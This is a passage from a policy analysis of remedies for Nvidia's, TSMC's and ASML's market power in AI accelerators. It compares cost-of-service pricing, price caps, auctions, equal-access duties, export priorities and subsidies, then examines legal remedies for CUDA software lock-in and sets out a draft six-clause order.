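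Market share is a less reliable sign than price of whether a remedy has worked. After mobile customers could keep their numbers when switching carriers, Verizon and AT&T cut prices by almost the same percentage. Verizon, which had the best service in Chen and colleagues' data, gained 1.3 percentage points of market share, while AT&T, which had the worst, lost 4.2. If Nvidia makes the best chips, its share could rise after a successful remedy, so the authority should judge the remedy mainly by what buyers pay for the computing they get.

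## Remedies for a natural monopoly

Governments have regulated natural monopolies for well over a century, mostly in railways, electricity and telephones. In the accelerator supply chain, lithography is the stage most like a utility, and chip design is much less like one. The same kinds of regulation would therefore work very differently on Nvidia, TSMC and ASML.

### AT&T as a regulated monopoly

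The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) ran most of the US telephone network for much of the twentieth century. Its president, Theodore Vail, argued that one company could serve the country better than competing networks whose customers could not call each other, and he accepted public regulation in return. From 1934 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) oversaw its interstate prices, while state commissions oversaw most local ones.

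Oversight was light at first. The FCC did not open a full formal inquiry into AT&T's interstate prices until 1965, and in 1967 it set an allowed return of 7 to 7.5% on the company's capital.

Regulation also protected AT&T from competition. AT&T's official price lists barred customers from attaching other companies' equipment to their phones. A company called Hush-A-Phone sold a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to keep conversations private. It complained to the FCC in 1948. The FCC sided with AT&T, but a court overruled that decision in 1956.

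Microwave radio eventually made a second long-distance network affordable. After a government lawsuit, AT&T gave up its local telephone companies in 1984. Local service remained a regulated monopoly, while long-distance became competitive. A regulator of AI accelerators could repeat the mistake made with AT&T by shielding a monopoly after its cost advantage has gone.

| | AT&T | Nvidia | TSMC |
|---|---|---|---|
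| Main assets | Wires and exchanges | Designs, software and engineers | Factories |
| How long they last | Decades | One or two years at the leading edge | Many years, for successive customers |
| What a regulator would price | A line or a minute's call | Computing, whose value depends on the task | A wafer made on a given process |
| Home regulator | United States | United States | Taiwan |

### Setting prices from costs

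Under cost-of-service pricing, a regulator limits a company's total revenue to

revenue = costs + allowed return × capital.

Costs include running expenses, wear on equipment and taxes. The allowed return is roughly what investors could earn elsewhere at similar risk. The price is the allowed revenue divided by expected sales.

In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia had direct costs of about $29.2 billion and operating expenses of $9.2 billion. Suppose a regulator valued its capital at $200 billion and allowed a return of 10% a year, or $5 billion a quarter. Ignoring tax, Nvidia could then collect $43.4 billion in revenue, 63% less than it did. Designs and software are hard to value, but valuing the capital $100 billion higher would raise the allowed revenue by only $2.5 billion.

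The regulated price would severely hurt rivals. A rival with the same operating expenses and direct cost per chip as Nvidia could break even with about 11% of Nvidia's output at Nvidia's current prices, but would need 65% at the regulated price. Google might decide that buying Nvidia's chips was cheaper than designing its own.

TSMC fits the formula better because it has factories to value. In 2024 its costs were about NT$1.57 trillion, and its property and equipment were worth about NT$3.2 trillion. With the same 10% return, its permitted revenue would have been about NT$1.89 trillion, 35% less than its actual revenue.

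### The classic objections

In 1962 Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed that regulating a company's return on capital encourages it to own too much capital. If investors need a return of 8% and the regulator allows 10%, each extra $1 billion of capital earns shareholders $20 million a year more than they need, even if the equipment is hardly used. Later studies of American electricity companies gave conflicting results on how much this happens in practice.

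Nvidia owns few factories, but it could still respond in this way through its advance payments to some suppliers. If the regulator counted them as capital, Nvidia would earn a return on all the capacity it paid for early, and would have a reason to reserve more than it needed. The same bias would lead TSMC to build too many factories, though customers might welcome the extra capacity during a shortage.

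Richard Posner, a legal scholar, made a broader case against regulation in his 1969 article *Natural Monopoly and Its Regulation*. He argued that much of a monopolist's profit is a transfer from customers to shareholders rather than a waste, and that new technology tends to erode monopolies anyway. He also argued that regulators know less than the companies they regulate, act slowly and often keep out newcomers. He concluded that regulation was probably not worth having. In a 1962 study, George Stigler and Claire Friedland had already found that regulation had no measurable effect on American electricity prices.

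Posner's argument is strong for accelerators during a shortage. If suppliers are already making all the chips they can, a lower price moves money from Nvidia to its customers without increasing the supply of chips. His confidence in new technology is better justified in chip design than in lithography, where ASML still has no rival.

### Capping a product that changes every year

A price cap avoids the problem that Averch and Johnson identified, because it fixes the price in advance and lets the company keep what it saves. British regulators applied one to British Telecom in 1984, and the FCC moved AT&T to one in 1989. Each year the price may rise by

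inflation − X,

where X is the improvement in productivity that the regulator expects. For AT&T it was 3%.

A price cap is harder to design for accelerators than for telephone calls, because accelerators change much more from year to year. If a regulator capped the price per chip, Nvidia could save money by delaying better chips. If it capped the price per unit of computing, it would have to measure how much computing each chip does. If it accepted Nvidia's figure of a 30-fold gain for Vera Rubin over Blackwell, but the gain for a typical customer were only threefold, the cap would allow a price ten times too high.

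Peak speed is easier to verify, but a price cap based on it would be easy to game. A designer could halve the memory, the most expensive component, and cut component costs by about a third without changing the chip's peak speed or its permitted price. Customers who need fast decoding would get a much worse chip.

Price regulation may also be too slow, because American utility price reviews often take most of a year, and Nvidia may have a new generation on sale by then. A regulator could leave each new platform uncapped for its first year to preserve the reward for improving it. In the quarter to October 2026, that cap would still have covered most of Nvidia's data-centre sales, because Vera Rubin, the new platform, brought in less than a fifth of them. But Nvidia could respond by cutting production of the older chips and pushing customers towards the uncapped ones.

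### Auctioning the monopoly

In a 1968 article, *Why Regulate Utilities?*, Harold Demsetz argued that a market with room for only one producer can still have many bidders. The government can award the contract to whichever company promises customers the lowest price. With enough bidders, that price should fall close to average cost, and no official has to calculate that cost.

Oliver Williamson argued in 1976 that franchise bidding works best for simple products and short contracts. He studied Oakland, California, which had awarded its cable television franchise largely on price. The winner fell behind schedule and asked for easier terms, and the city agreed to many of them because starting again would have been costly.

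Large AI companies already get some of the benefits of an auction by inviting several chip suppliers to compete for an order. A government could do the same for smaller buyers by pooling the orders of universities and public laboratories. Each offer would have to include the cost of moving the buyers' software to the bidder's chips. The government might also split the order between two suppliers, so that the runner-up would still be in business for the next round.

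Demsetz's solution, an auction, needs several companies that could do the job, and these are hardest to find where the case for natural monopoly is strongest. In lithography, an auction would achieve nothing because ASML would be the only qualified bidder.

### Narechania and Sitaraman's antimonopoly programme

The most developed proposal for applying utility law to AI is *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by the American law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024). They argue that competition lawsuits come too late and deal with one company at a time. They would add rules that apply in advance, along with industrial policy, public computing and companies owned by their users.

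One of these rules is structural separation, which bars a company from certain lines of business. For example, an American law of 1906 stopped railways from carrying most goods they had a stake in, so that they could not favour their own. Narechania and Sitaraman would separate cloud computing from AI models, but would not yet separate chips from cloud computing because combining them may have benefits. That caution is sensible because Google and Amazon both design chips and run clouds, and forcing them to choose could remove two of Nvidia's strongest rivals.

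User ownership has a partial precedent in lithography. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought a combined 23% of ASML and helped pay for its research on a machine they all needed. Their shares carried almost no voting rights, so they did not gain control over the machine's price.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, is among the critics of early regulation. He favours "permissionless innovation", in which companies can try new things first and governments deal with any harm later. Narechania and Sitaraman reply that the industry's structure is stable even if its technology changes, and that companies become harder to regulate as they gain political power.

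Events since 2024 only partly support them. Lithography and packaging are as concentrated as they expected, but Google has begun selling its chips to outsiders and several companies still compete in AI models. Sitaraman later wrote in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* that DeepSeek had caught the American giants "flat footed" with a fraction of their resources. A small newcomer's success is hard to reconcile with a stable oligopoly. Akimitsu objects to the general focus on AI models, which are the least concentrated part of the supply chain.

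### Equal access during a shortage

For hardware, Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that chip designers and manufacturers should have to serve all customers equally, at least until chips are easier to get. This duty would matter even more under a price cap. If buyers would pay $30,000 per chip for 10 million chips and the cap is $16,000, the companies that get the chips gain a total of $140 billion. Companies will lobby, exaggerate their needs and pay middlemen to get the chips.

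Equal treatment is hard to define. Suppose TSMC can package 50,000 chips, and three designers order 60,000, 30,000 and 10,000. Filling half of each order gives them 30,000, 15,000 and 5,000. If the second designer doubles its order next time, it gets about 23,000 and the others get less, so everyone soon learns to over-order. Serving the earliest orders first would favour Nvidia, which reserves capacity far ahead. Offering the same terms to anyone who makes the same commitment would too, because few rivals could afford to match Nvidia's.

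A simpler rule would reserve a small part of TSMC's capacity, perhaps a tenth, for smaller designers at the standard price. Nvidia would lose little, and the reserved capacity could make a large difference to a start-up.

Utilities with equal-access duties have usually also had to publish their prices. If Nvidia had to charge everyone the same published price, it could no longer favour loyal buyers, as some have accused it of doing. But hyperscalers would lose their discounts, and suppliers could see one another's prices, which would make it easier for them to avoid undercutting each other. In 1993, Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that concrete suppliers actually charged, and average prices rose by 15 to 20% within a year.

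Narechania and Sitaraman also admit that equal access is hard to enforce. The regulator relies on complaints, and a customer that needs chips may be afraid to file one.

### American buyers first

In the United States, the debate about who should get scarce chips has mostly been about China. The GAIN AI Act, proposed by Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren, would make chip exporters offer their products to American buyers first. Buyers would have 15 days to decide, according to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology. An exporter would also have to certify that it had no backlog of American orders, according to *"America First" for AI Chips*, by the law firm Baker Botts. While the shortage lasts, this condition would work much like an export ban on Nvidia's leading chips.

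The Senate included the proposal in its annual defence bill in October 2025, but the House of Representatives did not, and Congress left it out of the final law. A separate version was still in committee in March 2026, according to LegisTrack's *GAIN AI Act of 2025*. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* argued that the requirement would damage the global market for American companies' chips.

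The Commerce Department adopted a similar idea for some older chips in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets the bureau approve sales of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China case by case. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American orders or use foundry capacity needed to make similar or better chips for American users. Its shipments of a product to China also cannot exceed half of what it has shipped to users in the United States.

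Export policy tightened again after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November amid national-security concerns. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes a new rule that month as the first policy response to the scandal.

Congress may soon go further. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to add three export-control bills to the next defence bill. Congressional leaders had not yet released the final text. The main export-control bill would stop Nvidia from selling Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

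An earlier text of that bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act*, would require the Commerce Department to certify, before licensing a sale of less advanced chips, that the sale would not reduce American buyers' supply of chips or of parts such as high-bandwidth memory. It would not give those buyers a right of first refusal.

These measures serve national security more than competition. Nvidia sells so few H200s to customers in China that redirecting all of them would hardly shorten the queue. Giving Americans priority also doesn't help an American university waiting behind Microsoft, and it leaves Nvidia free to set its prices.

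### Public computing

A public option is a service the government offers alongside private ones. Narechania and Sitaraman propose a public cloud for AI, which would give researchers affordable computing and pressure private clouds to lower their prices. They cite a supercomputer that Japan was building to serve AI companies.

They also warn that a government can call a programme public while buying the service from the companies the programme is meant to compete with. Their example is the National AI Research Resource, a US plan to give researchers computing power. The plan left room for commercial cloud providers, and Nvidia donated computing power to the pilot that began in 2024.

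A government-owned data centre would do little to weaken Nvidia's position if it were full of Nvidia's chips. It would save researchers the cloud company's mark-up but not Nvidia's. To help rivals, it would need to buy some of their chips and publish the software that makes them work. Its size also matters, because a public cloud accounting for 1% of demand could help thousands of researchers without affecting Nvidia's prices.

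Governments can also own shares in chipmakers. Taiwan's government put up about half the money to found TSMC in 1987 and still owns about 6%, and the US government took roughly a tenth of Intel in 2025. Government investment can keep a company in business or pay for a factory, but it doesn't necessarily lower prices, because a government that owns shares also gains from high profits.

### Why Washington and Brussels cannot set TSMC's prices

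A utility regulator can inspect a company's accounts, fix its prices and order it to keep serving customers because the company cannot move its pipes or wires to another country. Regulators in Washington and Brussels have no such power over TSMC's factories in Taiwan. If either capped what TSMC could charge customers in its jurisdiction, TSMC could sell its scarce capacity to customers elsewhere. Many of the wafers TSMC makes for Nvidia also go to packaging plants and server makers in Asia before the finished product reaches America or Europe.

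The United States could regulate the prices TSMC charges at its factories in Arizona. But it has paid TSMC to build there, and a price cap would discourage the company from building more. Taiwan's government could regulate prices at all of TSMC's factories on the island, but the savings would go mostly to foreign customers, at the expense of one of Taiwan's most important companies.

AI companies might not benefit if TSMC lowered its prices. Even if TSMC received a third of Nvidia's direct costs, a 20% cut in TSMC's prices would save Nvidia less than 2% of the price of its chips, and Nvidia would have little reason to pass the saving on while its chips were scarce.

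The US government has more influence over which customers TSMC supplies. In 2020 it barred foreign factories that used American technology from making chips for Huawei without a licence, and TSMC stopped supplying the company. The January 2026 export rule also affects foundry capacity indirectly, through the certifications it requires from Nvidia. Under either rule, the government can block a sale but cannot make TSMC serve a customer or lower its price.

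Akimitsu similarly argues that competition law cannot "compel a second firm into existence" in lithography. But whether a supplier can be regulated depends on which government is acting. ASML is a Dutch company, so European lawmakers could regulate its prices. They have little reason to, because most of its customers for advanced machines are in Asia and the United States.

### Paying for a second supplier

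Governments that cannot regulate a foreign supplier can pay for an alternative. The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $52.7 billion for semiconductor programmes. In late 2024 the Commerce Department awarded up to $7.9 billion to Intel, $6.6 billion to TSMC and $4.7 billion to Samsung for factories in the United States.

The effect of these grants on competition depends on who receives them. A TSMC factory in Arizona makes supply safer if Taiwan's factories stop, but TSMC still sets the price. Money for Intel or Samsung could create a stronger rival. Narechania and Sitaraman point out that the programme aimed for at least two groups of advanced factories without requiring two independent companies to run them. Narechania and Sitaraman would make competition one of the tests for a grant.

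If the market is a natural monopoly, the subsidy may never end. In the earlier scale case, keeping two firms in business at the capped price of $16,000 would cost taxpayers $60 billion a year. This is the cost of the second design, which buyers would otherwise pay.

A temporary subsidy makes more sense if the newcomer mainly lacks experience. Foundries are a better candidate than lithography because several companies already make advanced chips, and a rival could catch up as it learns to make fewer faulty chips.

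A new factory needs customers as well as money. Akimitsu makes the same point about gallium refining. A new refinery needs guaranteed buyers, because the dominant supplier can cut its price until the newcomer fails. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies appeared. Intel was also short of customers, and said in July 2025 that it might stop developing its next manufacturing process, 14A, if no large outside customer committed to it.

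Large buyers can sometimes create a second supplier themselves. When IBM chose Intel's processor for its personal computer in the early 1980s, it insisted on a second source, and Intel licensed its designs to AMD. Nvidia could similarly support a second foundry by giving part of its business to Intel or Samsung. But a chip designed for TSMC's process needs extensive redesign before another foundry can make it, so a government that wants a second foundry may have to help pay for the redesign as well as the factory.

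## Remedies for software lock-in

A government can make it easier to leave CUDA by limiting the restrictions in Nvidia's licence, protecting rivals who build compatible software, or making Nvidia publish its interfaces, the commands and formats that let programs work together. It can also support open standards, refuse to buy code that runs on only one make of chip, or order Nvidia to sell its software separately. Small buyers would gain the most from these remedies, but none would lower prices much if scale were the cause of the market's concentration.

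### The translation clause in the CUDA licence

NVIDIA's *EULA* (2026), which anyone who installs CUDA has to accept, forbids users to reverse engineer, decompile or disassemble the output of CUDA's tools "for the purpose of translating such output artifacts to target a non-NVIDIA platform". Reverse engineering means examining a product to work out how it operates, and decompiling means turning a finished program back into something like its source code. The output of CUDA's tools is mostly compiled programs, which ZLUDA converts to run on AMD's GPUs.

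Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia bans using translation layers for CUDA software* traces the translation-layer clause in the installed licence to CUDA 11.6 and suggests that it targeted ZLUDA and some Chinese GPU makers. According to TrendForce, the clause had been in the online licence since 2021, and Nvidia had warned users but had not acted against anyone.

The clause does not mention source code. Developers own the programs they write, and both AMD's HIPIFY and the SCALE compiler take source code as input. Moore Threads has said that its conversion tools fall outside the licence.

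Two other terms could matter more. Nvidia licenses CUDA for developing applications "only for use in systems with NVIDIA GPUs". A company that writes a program with Nvidia's tools and then sells a version for AMD's chips might breach this term, depending on whether a court treats the two versions as one application. Nvidia can also end the licence of anyone who starts or joins legal proceedings against it over the software, so a company that depends on CUDA would take a serious risk by suing.

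### Whether the clause binds

A contract binds only those who accept it, and someone who buys a finished program may never have installed CUDA. Nvidia tries to bind these buyers too by requiring developers to sell their programs on terms consistent with its own. It is also unclear whether ZLUDA decompiles anything, because much of what it converts is PTX, an intermediate code for which Nvidia publishes a manual. Translating a documented language looks more like compiling than decompiling.

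A long dispute between two makers of statistical software is the best guide to how courts might treat the clause. Customers of SAS, an American company, had written many programs in its SAS language. World Programming, a British company, built a cheaper system to run them. It bought copies of a student edition of SAS, ran the same programs through both systems and adjusted its own until the results were similar. SAS's licence banned reverse engineering and allowed only "non-production" use.

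SAS sued in both countries, and the courts reached opposite results on the same licence. British courts held that European law overrode the restrictions, although the parties had chosen the law of North Carolina. In the United States, the Fourth Circuit upheld a ruling that World Programming had broken the contract, in *SAS Institute, Inc. v. World Programming Limited* (2017). The jury had awarded $26.4 million in damages, which a North Carolina law on unfair trade practices tripled to $79.1 million.

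Nvidia could not count on the same outcome. Delaware law governs its licence, and disputes go to courts in California, which do not have to follow the Fourth Circuit. The jury had also found that World Programming obtained the software by fraud, and the courts refused SAS an injunction. But the case shows that an American court may enforce a ban on reverse engineering even against a company that never saw its rival's source code.

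European law starts from the European Union's *Directive 2009/24/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), usually called the Software Directive. Anyone entitled to use a program may observe, study and test it to learn the ideas behind it. They may also decompile it if they meet three conditions:

- Decompiling is indispensable for making an independently written program work with other programs.
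- The necessary information is not already readily available.
- They decompile only the parts they need.

They cannot use what they learn to write a program whose code is substantially similar. Contract terms that take away these rights are void.

These rights clearly help a company that studies CUDA to write its own version, but they may not fully protect ZLUDA's users. The directive lets people decompile a program to obtain information, whereas ZLUDA translates a program to run it. A court could treat that translation as ordinary use of a program the customer has paid for, or as an adaptation that needs permission. If the court found part of the clause unenforceable, the rest would still apply, because Nvidia's licence requires unenforceable terms to be narrowed instead of deleted.

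### Who owns an interface

Even if no licence binds it, a rival has to consider copyright. In *Google v. Oracle*, the US Supreme Court considered Google's use of commands from the Java programming language in its Android phone software. Java's "declaring code" names each function and sets its place among the others, and separate "implementing code" carries the function out. Google copied the declaring code so that Java programmers could use commands they already knew, and wrote its own implementing code.

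The Supreme Court ruled 6–2 for Google in April 2021. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Supreme Court’s Decision in Google v. Oracle* explains that the justices assumed, without deciding, that copyright covered the roughly 11,500 copied lines, and then held that Google's use was fair. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Google LLC v. Oracle Am., Inc*, the Court thought Oracle's losses came from programmers' familiarity with the commands rather than from the code's creativity. It also feared that Oracle could gain too much control over new applications.

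Both points apply well to CUDA, whose commands are valuable largely because so many developers know them. But the Congressional Research Service's *Google v. Oracle* (2021) calls the holding "relatively narrow". Google used Java's commands on smartphones, a new setting where Oracle had little success, whereas AMD would use CUDA's to compete directly with Nvidia, which makes fair use harder to argue. AMD's HIP reduces the legal risk by giving most functions new names, such as hipMalloc for Nvidia's cudaMalloc.

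European law is clearer. In *SAS Institute* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that copyright in a program does not cover what the program does, its programming language or its file formats. The court reasoned that protecting functions would let companies monopolise ideas. It left open whether a language could qualify for copyright as a separate work. It also warned that copying from a manual could infringe, and the defendant, World Programming, later lost on that point in Britain.

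| Act | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Running CUDA to learn how it behaves | Legal for a licensed user | May breach the licence |
| Decompiling Nvidia's software | Legal if compatibility requires it | Can be fair use, but may breach the licence |
| Using CUDA's function names | Probably legal | Possibly fair use |
| Copying Nvidia's library code | Infringes copyright | Infringes copyright |

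SAS later brought another copyright case in the United States. Jones, Johnson and Esquenet (2023) report that SAS lost on appeal because it could not show which parts of its software were protected by copyright, after World Programming had shown that much of it was not. World Programming therefore owed SAS a large sum for breaking a licence but nothing for copying how SAS's software worked. For a company building CUDA-compatible software in America, the licence may be a bigger danger than copyright.

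### What earlier remedies achieved

Governments have tried to open up dominant computer platforms before, with mixed results.

| Case | Main remedy | Time taken | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 1969 | Separate prices for software | Six months from announcement to start | Independent software firms grew; IBM still led in mainframes |
| Microsoft, US, 2002 | Publish Windows interfaces; no retaliation | Four and a half years from lawsuit to judgment | Windows kept its lead on PCs; rivals grew on the web and phones |
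| Microsoft, EU, 2004 | Publish server protocols | Five years from complaint to decision, then three and a half to compliance | Rival server software became more compatible |
| Intel, US, 2010 | Keep PCI Express open; warn compiler users | Under eight months from complaint to settlement | GPU makers kept a fast connection to Intel's processors |

**IBM** used to include software, training and engineers' help in the price of its computers. In June 1969, five months after the US government sued it for monopolisation, it announced that it would charge separately for most of these and cut its hardware prices by 3%. No court had ordered the change, and the government dropped its case in 1982. Independent software companies already existed, but they found it easier to compete once IBM's software no longer seemed free.

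Selling software separately from hardware would do less to open up CUDA than it did for IBM's mainframe software. IBM's software could run on other companies' mainframes once rivals such as Amdahl built machines that followed the same instructions. Nvidia's compiled libraries work only on Nvidia's chips, so a customer using AMD chips would have no use for them.

The saving for Nvidia's customers would also be small. Nvidia's R&D was 7.3% of its revenue in the July 2026 quarter. If half of that went on software, a cost-based price for the software would be about $1,100 on a $30,000 chip, so a customer using only open software would save less than 4%. Nvidia could also charge the same for a chip without CUDA, as Microsoft did when the European Commission made it offer Windows without its media player. Microsoft reported fewer than 2,000 sales of that version in its first year or so.

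**Microsoft** faced a more ambitious remedy in the United States. A trial judge ordered the company broken up in 2000, but an appeals court overturned the order, though it agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly. The 2002 judgment required Microsoft to disclose the Windows interfaces that its own browser and media player used, and to license the communication protocols that connected Windows PCs to its servers. It also barred Microsoft from punishing PC makers for supporting rivals.

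Publishing the protocols proved much harder than planned. Microsoft's documentation was so incomplete that the court extended parts of the judgment from 2007 to 2011. By then, much of the competition had moved to web services and phones, which depended little on the protocols. The ban on retaliation may have helped Google and other newcomers, but nobody can tell how Microsoft would have treated them without it.

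The European case concerned servers that handle shared files, printers and user accounts in an office. In March 2004, the European Commission fined Microsoft €497 million and gave it 120 days to publish the information rival servers needed to work with Windows. Microsoft did not comply fully until October 2007. Regulators disputed the quality of its documents and then the fees it charged, which had started at several per cent of a licensee's revenue. Microsoft eventually agreed to provide the information for a single payment of €10,000. Its penalties for delay totalled more than €1.1 billion.

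The developers of Samba, free software that lets other computers act as Windows servers, paid the €10,000 in December 2007. Five years later they released a version that could manage the user accounts of a whole Windows office. The remedy therefore worked for Samba, but it took almost nine years from the decision. Microsoft took three and a half years just to comply, and Nvidia would probably release two or three generations of chips in that time.

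European authorities could use the same legal basis against a dominant chip company. The Software Directive allows them to apply competition law when a dominant supplier withholds information needed for compatibility. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice made some of these cases easier to bring when it ruled on Google's refusal to allow an electric-car charging app on Android Auto, its platform for car screens. The court held that such a refusal can be illegal even if the app could survive without the platform, provided the owner built the platform for others to use. Nvidia could argue that the ruling doesn't apply to CUDA, because it built CUDA for outside developers but never for other companies' chips.

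Intel's case is the closest to CUDA because it involved a compiler. Programs built with Intel's compiler checked who had made the processor and could run slower code on an AMD chip, even if the chip supported the faster version. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required Intel to tell developers about this and to set up a $10 million fund to help them rebuild their programs with another compiler. Intel did not have to make its compiler work equally well for AMD. AMD recovered years later, far more because of better processors than because of the warning to developers.

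The FTC also worried that Intel could weaken GPUs by changing PCI Express, the connection between a GPU and the main processor. Intel had to keep this connection available for six years without limiting GPUs' performance. Nvidia clearly stood to benefit, since its early AI chips sat in servers with Intel processors. Intel might have kept the connection open anyway, because its customers wanted GPUs. But the promise was easy to keep and to check, unlike Microsoft's duty to document its protocols.

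### Open standards and voluntary openings

A standard that several companies control can reduce lock-in without a court or regulatory order. The Unified Acceleration (UXL) Foundation, which Intel, Google, Arm, Qualcomm and others launched in 2023, develops common programming tools based on Intel's oneAPI. Neither Nvidia nor AMD was a founding member. Like OpenCL before it, UXL has to persuade developers to leave tools that already work. PyTorch and Triton have probably done more for portability, because developers chose them for convenience and also got support for several chips.

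UALink, an open standard for connecting accelerators within a rack, is an alternative to Nvidia's NVLink. AMD, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others formed the group behind it in 2024 and published the first full specification in April 2025. But Shan and colleagues report that suitable UALink switches were not ready for AMD's Helios rack, so AMD sends UALink traffic through Broadcom's Ethernet switches.

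AMD uses only 432 of the 512 lanes on each Broadcom switch because the switch's capacity does not divide evenly among 72 GPUs, so about 16% of the lanes sit idle. Nvidia designed its own switch for a 72-GPU rack and leaves none idle. An open market for switches may eventually offer better choices and lower prices, but for now Nvidia benefits from designing the parts together. UALink also does not solve the CUDA problem, since a faster link does not help a program written for one chip run on another.

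Nvidia has opened some technology voluntarily. Since 2025 it has offered NVLink to companies that design their own processors, although mainly for use alongside Nvidia's products. It went further when it accepted AMD's code into the data-moving library NIXL. AMD had been maintaining its own copy of the library, called RIXL, and had to repeat much of the work whenever Nvidia changed the original.

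At Nvidia's 2026 developer conference, Shan and colleagues asked NIXL's maintainers whether they would accept AMD's changes, as they had accepted Amazon's, and the maintainers said yes. AMD submitted its code on 15 May, and Nvidia merged it on 4 June, after AMD had shown that the code would not affect Nvidia's chips. In a later test, data moved between two AMD servers at 341 gigabits a second without any Nvidia network hardware.

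Part of the barrier was therefore that AMD had not asked, and no order can fix that. But the new code is off by default, and in July the project still had no regular automated tests on AMD's GPUs. Nvidia also has more reason to share NIXL than its mathematical libraries, because a data-moving library becomes more useful when every serving engine supports it, while fast matrix arithmetic is a direct reason to buy Nvidia's chips. Nvidia is likely to voluntarily open the software it loses least by sharing, and it can later reverse that decision.

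### Public purchasing

Public buyers can insist on portable code without proving that anyone broke the law. The US Department of Energy has come close to doing this with its supercomputers. Its Summit machine used Nvidia's GPUs, while the later Frontier and El Capitan used AMD's and Aurora used Intel's. Scientists who wanted to use all of them could not write only in Nvidia's CUDA. The department spent about $1.8 billion between 2016 and 2024 on software and related research for the newer machines. Part of that money supported tools such as Kokkos, which lets a programmer write a calculation once and compile it for each make of chip.

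Few public buyers have that much money or control over their software. Suppose a smaller buyer, such as a group of universities, buys 5,000 chips at $30,000 each, and portable code adds $4 million to its costs. A second bidder would only have to lower the chip price by about 2.7% to cover the added cost. The universities could also share the code with others, which would spread the cost further.

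A badly written procurement requirement would achieve little. In the late 1980s the US government began to require that many of the computers it bought support POSIX, a standard set of operating-system functions. Microsoft added a minimal version to Windows NT, which met the requirement but was of little use to programmers. A tender for AI software should therefore require suppliers to run the buyer's own models on two makes of chip and report speed and accuracy for both. It should also allow exceptions, because a research group may need a feature that only one chip has.

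### A draft order on CUDA

An order could contain six clauses:

1. Nvidia may not stop customers from translating programs they are entitled to use, or from running programs they developed with CUDA on other chips. It may not end a customer's licence for going to court or complaining to an authority.
2. Nvidia may not use copyright, or patents that compatibility requires, against independently written software that accepts CUDA's commands. Copying its library code remains illegal.
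3. Nvidia must publish full documentation of CUDA's public interfaces on the day it releases each version, along with the tests it uses to check that they work correctly.
4. In open-source projects that it controls, Nvidia must judge rivals' code by the same technical rules as its own, provided the rivals supply the engineers and machines to test it.
5. Nvidia may change CUDA whenever it likes, but not in a way that breaks rivals' software without improving its own products.
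6. Independent engineers check compliance, with daily fines for delay. The order ends after five years unless the authority can show that it is still needed.

The limit on changes is modeled on the FTC's order against Intel, which banned design changes that hurt a rival's product and brought no real benefit to Intel's own. The patent promise is necessary because the Software Directive doesn't affect patents, so a rival could respect Nvidia's copyright and still be sued over its patents.

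Nvidia would probably object that the order lets rivals free-ride on its investment, weakens security and slows the joint design of chips and software. The table rates how strong each objection is against the first five clauses.

| Clause | Free-riding | Security | Slower joint design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom to translate | Weak | Weak | None |
| Compatible software | Moderate | Weak | None |
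| Documentation and tests | Strong for the tests | Moderate | Weak |
| Rivals' code in shared projects | Weak if rivals pay | Moderate | Moderate |
| Limit on harmful changes | Weak | Moderate | Strong |

The supervision clause would mainly add cost. Microsoft paid for a three-person technical committee under its US antitrust judgment, and Nvidia could easily afford a similar one.

### Free-riding

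The free-riding objection has some force against the compatible-software clause, which would let AMD benefit from developers' familiarity with CUDA without having taught them. But AMD would still have to write its own libraries, and Nvidia would still need fast software to sell its chips.

The tests are different because Nvidia would be handing over finished work. They might also be the most valuable part of the order, because checking the ported code may now be the most expensive part of a port. An authority could let Nvidia charge rivals a share of the cost of writing the tests. It should set the fee itself, since Microsoft and the Commission spent years arguing about one.

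A delay before publication would also protect Nvidia's investment. IBM promised the European Commission in 1984 that it would disclose new mainframe interfaces within four months of announcing a product. Four months is a sixth of a two-year chip generation but a third of a one-year generation, so the same delay would now put a rival at a much greater disadvantage.

### Security

Translated programs run on the rival's chip, so a fault in the translation would normally harm the rival's customers, not Nvidia's. Nvidia has a better argument for withholding documents and tests that reveal how its drivers separate one cloud customer's data from another's. The US judgment against Microsoft excused the company from disclosing details if doing so would weaken encryption, authentication and similar protections. The same exception would suit Nvidia, as long as the independent engineers decide what it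 covers. The limit on harmful changes also needs an exception for urgent security repairs.

American officials may worry more about China, because Chinese chipmakers could use anything Nvidia publishes. Moore Threads and others already build CUDA-compatible software, so the freedom to translate would help them little. Nvidia's tests might help them more. An American authority could give the tests only to approved companies, though this would exclude open-source volunteers like those who did much of the work on Samba.

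### Joint design

Nvidia often changes its chips and CUDA together. If it had to discuss each change with rivals first, or keep old interfaces for years, new chips could arrive later or run more slowly. Intel's promise to keep PCI Express covered an existing industry standard, whereas CUDA gains new functions with every generation of chips. The draft order therefore does not freeze any interfaces and requires Nvidia to publish them only at release. It also leaves out NVLink, where the benefits of designing the parts together are clearest.

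The limit on harmful changes would still cause disputes, since Nvidia could find some benefit in almost any change. Engineers might also avoid useful changes for fear of a fine. An authority could protect them by requiring rivals to prove that a change had no real benefit, or it could drop the limit if Nvidia accepted the other clauses.

The first two clauses could take effect on the day of the order, because they only require Nvidia not to sue or cancel licences. An authority that wants to act quickly could start with them while engineers work out what the documentation and tests must contain. AMD and ZLUDA's developers could then invest in translation with less legal risk, but their customers would still have to tune the translated programs for speed and check the results.

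## Antitrust cases and merger reviews of Nvidia

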